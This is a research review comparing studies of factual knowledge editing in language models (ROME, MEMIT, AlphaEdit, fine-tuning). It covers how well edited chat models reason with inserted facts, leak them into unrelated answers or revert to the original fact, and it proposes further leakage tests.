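Ye and colleagues tested whether edited chat models could reason with their new facts. They edited four models with fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT, one fact at a time, and asked EVOKE's multi-hop questions in each model's ordinary chat format. After changing Spike Hughes's origin from London to Philadelphia, for example, they asked which famous food is associated with the city he comes from. The prompt did not include the new fact or an instruction to reason step by step.

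Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored each answer from 0 to 5 for how well it used the new fact. An answer based on the old fact scored 0. These scores had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings of 100 answers.

The table gives the average chat scores, rescaled to 100. For comparison, the last two columns show how often the edited model gave the edit target a higher probability than the right answer when the same questions were scored as text completion.

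| Model | Chat, unedited | Chat, ROME | Chat, MEMIT | Target preferred, ROME | Target preferred, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 44.2% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 32.6% | 43.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 64.6 | 57.6 | 40.5% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 65.8 | 60.8 | 30.2% | 28.6% |

Scores rose with the models' general ability, though four models are too few to establish a trend. Answers tended to succeed or fail completely. With ROME in Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of answers received full marks and 24.2% received zero. ROME and MEMIT did better than fine-tuning and MEND in all four models, and their answers usually remained fluent.

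Ye and colleagues conclude that a model can still reason soundly in chat after an edit that overfits in text completion. On the multi-hop questions, however, the two settings differ less than this suggests. Even in text completion, ROME left the right answer ahead of the edit's target on about 70% of these questions in Qwen3.5-9B. With the same edits, the target was ahead on about two thirds of the questions about the subject's other facts.

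Chat probably helps because it lets the model write down intermediate steps. After ROME edits, 81.3% of Qwen3.5-9B's correct answers stated the edited fact and then used it, close to the 75% that reasoned step by step before editing. Once the model has written "Philadelphia", it only needs to recall a food associated with that city, and the edit did not change that association.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, got worse results with AlphaEdit in the much larger Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They inserted 24 false stories, each split into many single-sentence edits. In one story, people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the model tasks such as programming a smart oven or describing safety rules for commercial bakeries. The edited model often learned one part of a story but did not apply the story consistently, and its new beliefs did not withstand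 challenges.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the results. Ye and colleagues' example questions name the edited subject, which triggers the edit, but a question about bakery safety might not contain the subject phrase of an edit about baking temperature. Splitting a story into many edits may also give several edits the same subject key, which could make them interfere with one another.

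Slocum and colleagues had more success when they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents about each story. Without precautions, this training made the model bring up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions. They reduced the problem by marking the synthetic documents with a tag and mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Unwanted mentions of a new fact therefore also occur with methods that don't use a subject key.

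### Other questions about the subject in chat

In chat, Ye and colleagues asked only questions that depended on the edited fact. They tested the subject's other facts only by comparing probabilities in text completion. Their chat results can therefore show how well the model uses the new fact, but not whether leakage has gone.

An edit that leaks badly could still do well on multi-hop questions. Suppose it makes the model write "Philadelphia" in response to any question about Spike Hughes. If a multi-hop question asks about the food of his home city, "Philadelphia" is the correct first step, and the model can go on to name cheesesteaks. The same word is an error if a same-subject question asks about his profession.

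The scoring could also miss leakage within an answer, because it focuses on whether the model used the new fact. In one example, a MEMIT edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play, to Tamil. When asked where that language is official, Qwen3.5-9B correctly named places in India and Sri Lanka but called the play a Tamil epic poem, although the edit had not changed its genre. Ye and colleagues do not show how the unedited model would have described the play, so the wrong genre may have been an existing error or a guess based on the new language.

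Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, came closer to testing leakage in chat. They used MEMIT to make 50 separate edits to Llama-2-7B-chat. After each edit, GPT-4 played a user who asked up to five questions about the subject and related facts without giving away the answer. Human annotators then read the conversations.

Ma and colleagues found obvious false statements in 78% of the conversations. In 16%, the edited model's output described a real person or thing as fictional, and in 38% it returned to the original fact. The 78% is not a leakage rate, because the paper counts all obvious false statements together, whether or not they concern the subject's other facts, and does not report how often the unedited model produced them in similar conversations. GPT-4 also had instructions to look for confusion, so ordinary users might see fewer errors.

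Conversation can also weaken the edit itself. Ma and colleagues placed simulated dialogues about the subject before the edit prompt and checked whether the model's answer contained the edit target. ROME's success rate fell from 99.9% to 56.7%, and MEMIT's from 99.9% to 81.6%. When a pronoun replaced the subject's name in the final question, the rates fell further, to 27.1% for ROME and 44.7% for MEMIT. If the model often fails to give the edited fact after a dialogue, the edit may also leak less there, but Ma and colleagues did not measure this.

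It is hard to predict how much an edit would leak into a chat answer about another fact. If the model begins its reply with "Spike Hughes was a", the next word should be a profession or nationality, which makes "Philadelphia" less likely. ROME also penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "[subject] is a", which might reduce leakage here. But the name would then appear in both the question and the reply, giving the edit two places to act.

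Researchers could settle this by rewriting EVOKE's 458 same-subject prompts as chat questions, such as "What is Spike Hughes's profession?" They could compare answers before and after the edit, counting correct answers that were lost and unwanted mentions of the target. Answers from the unedited model with the new fact in its prompt would also help show which changes are reasonable inferences.
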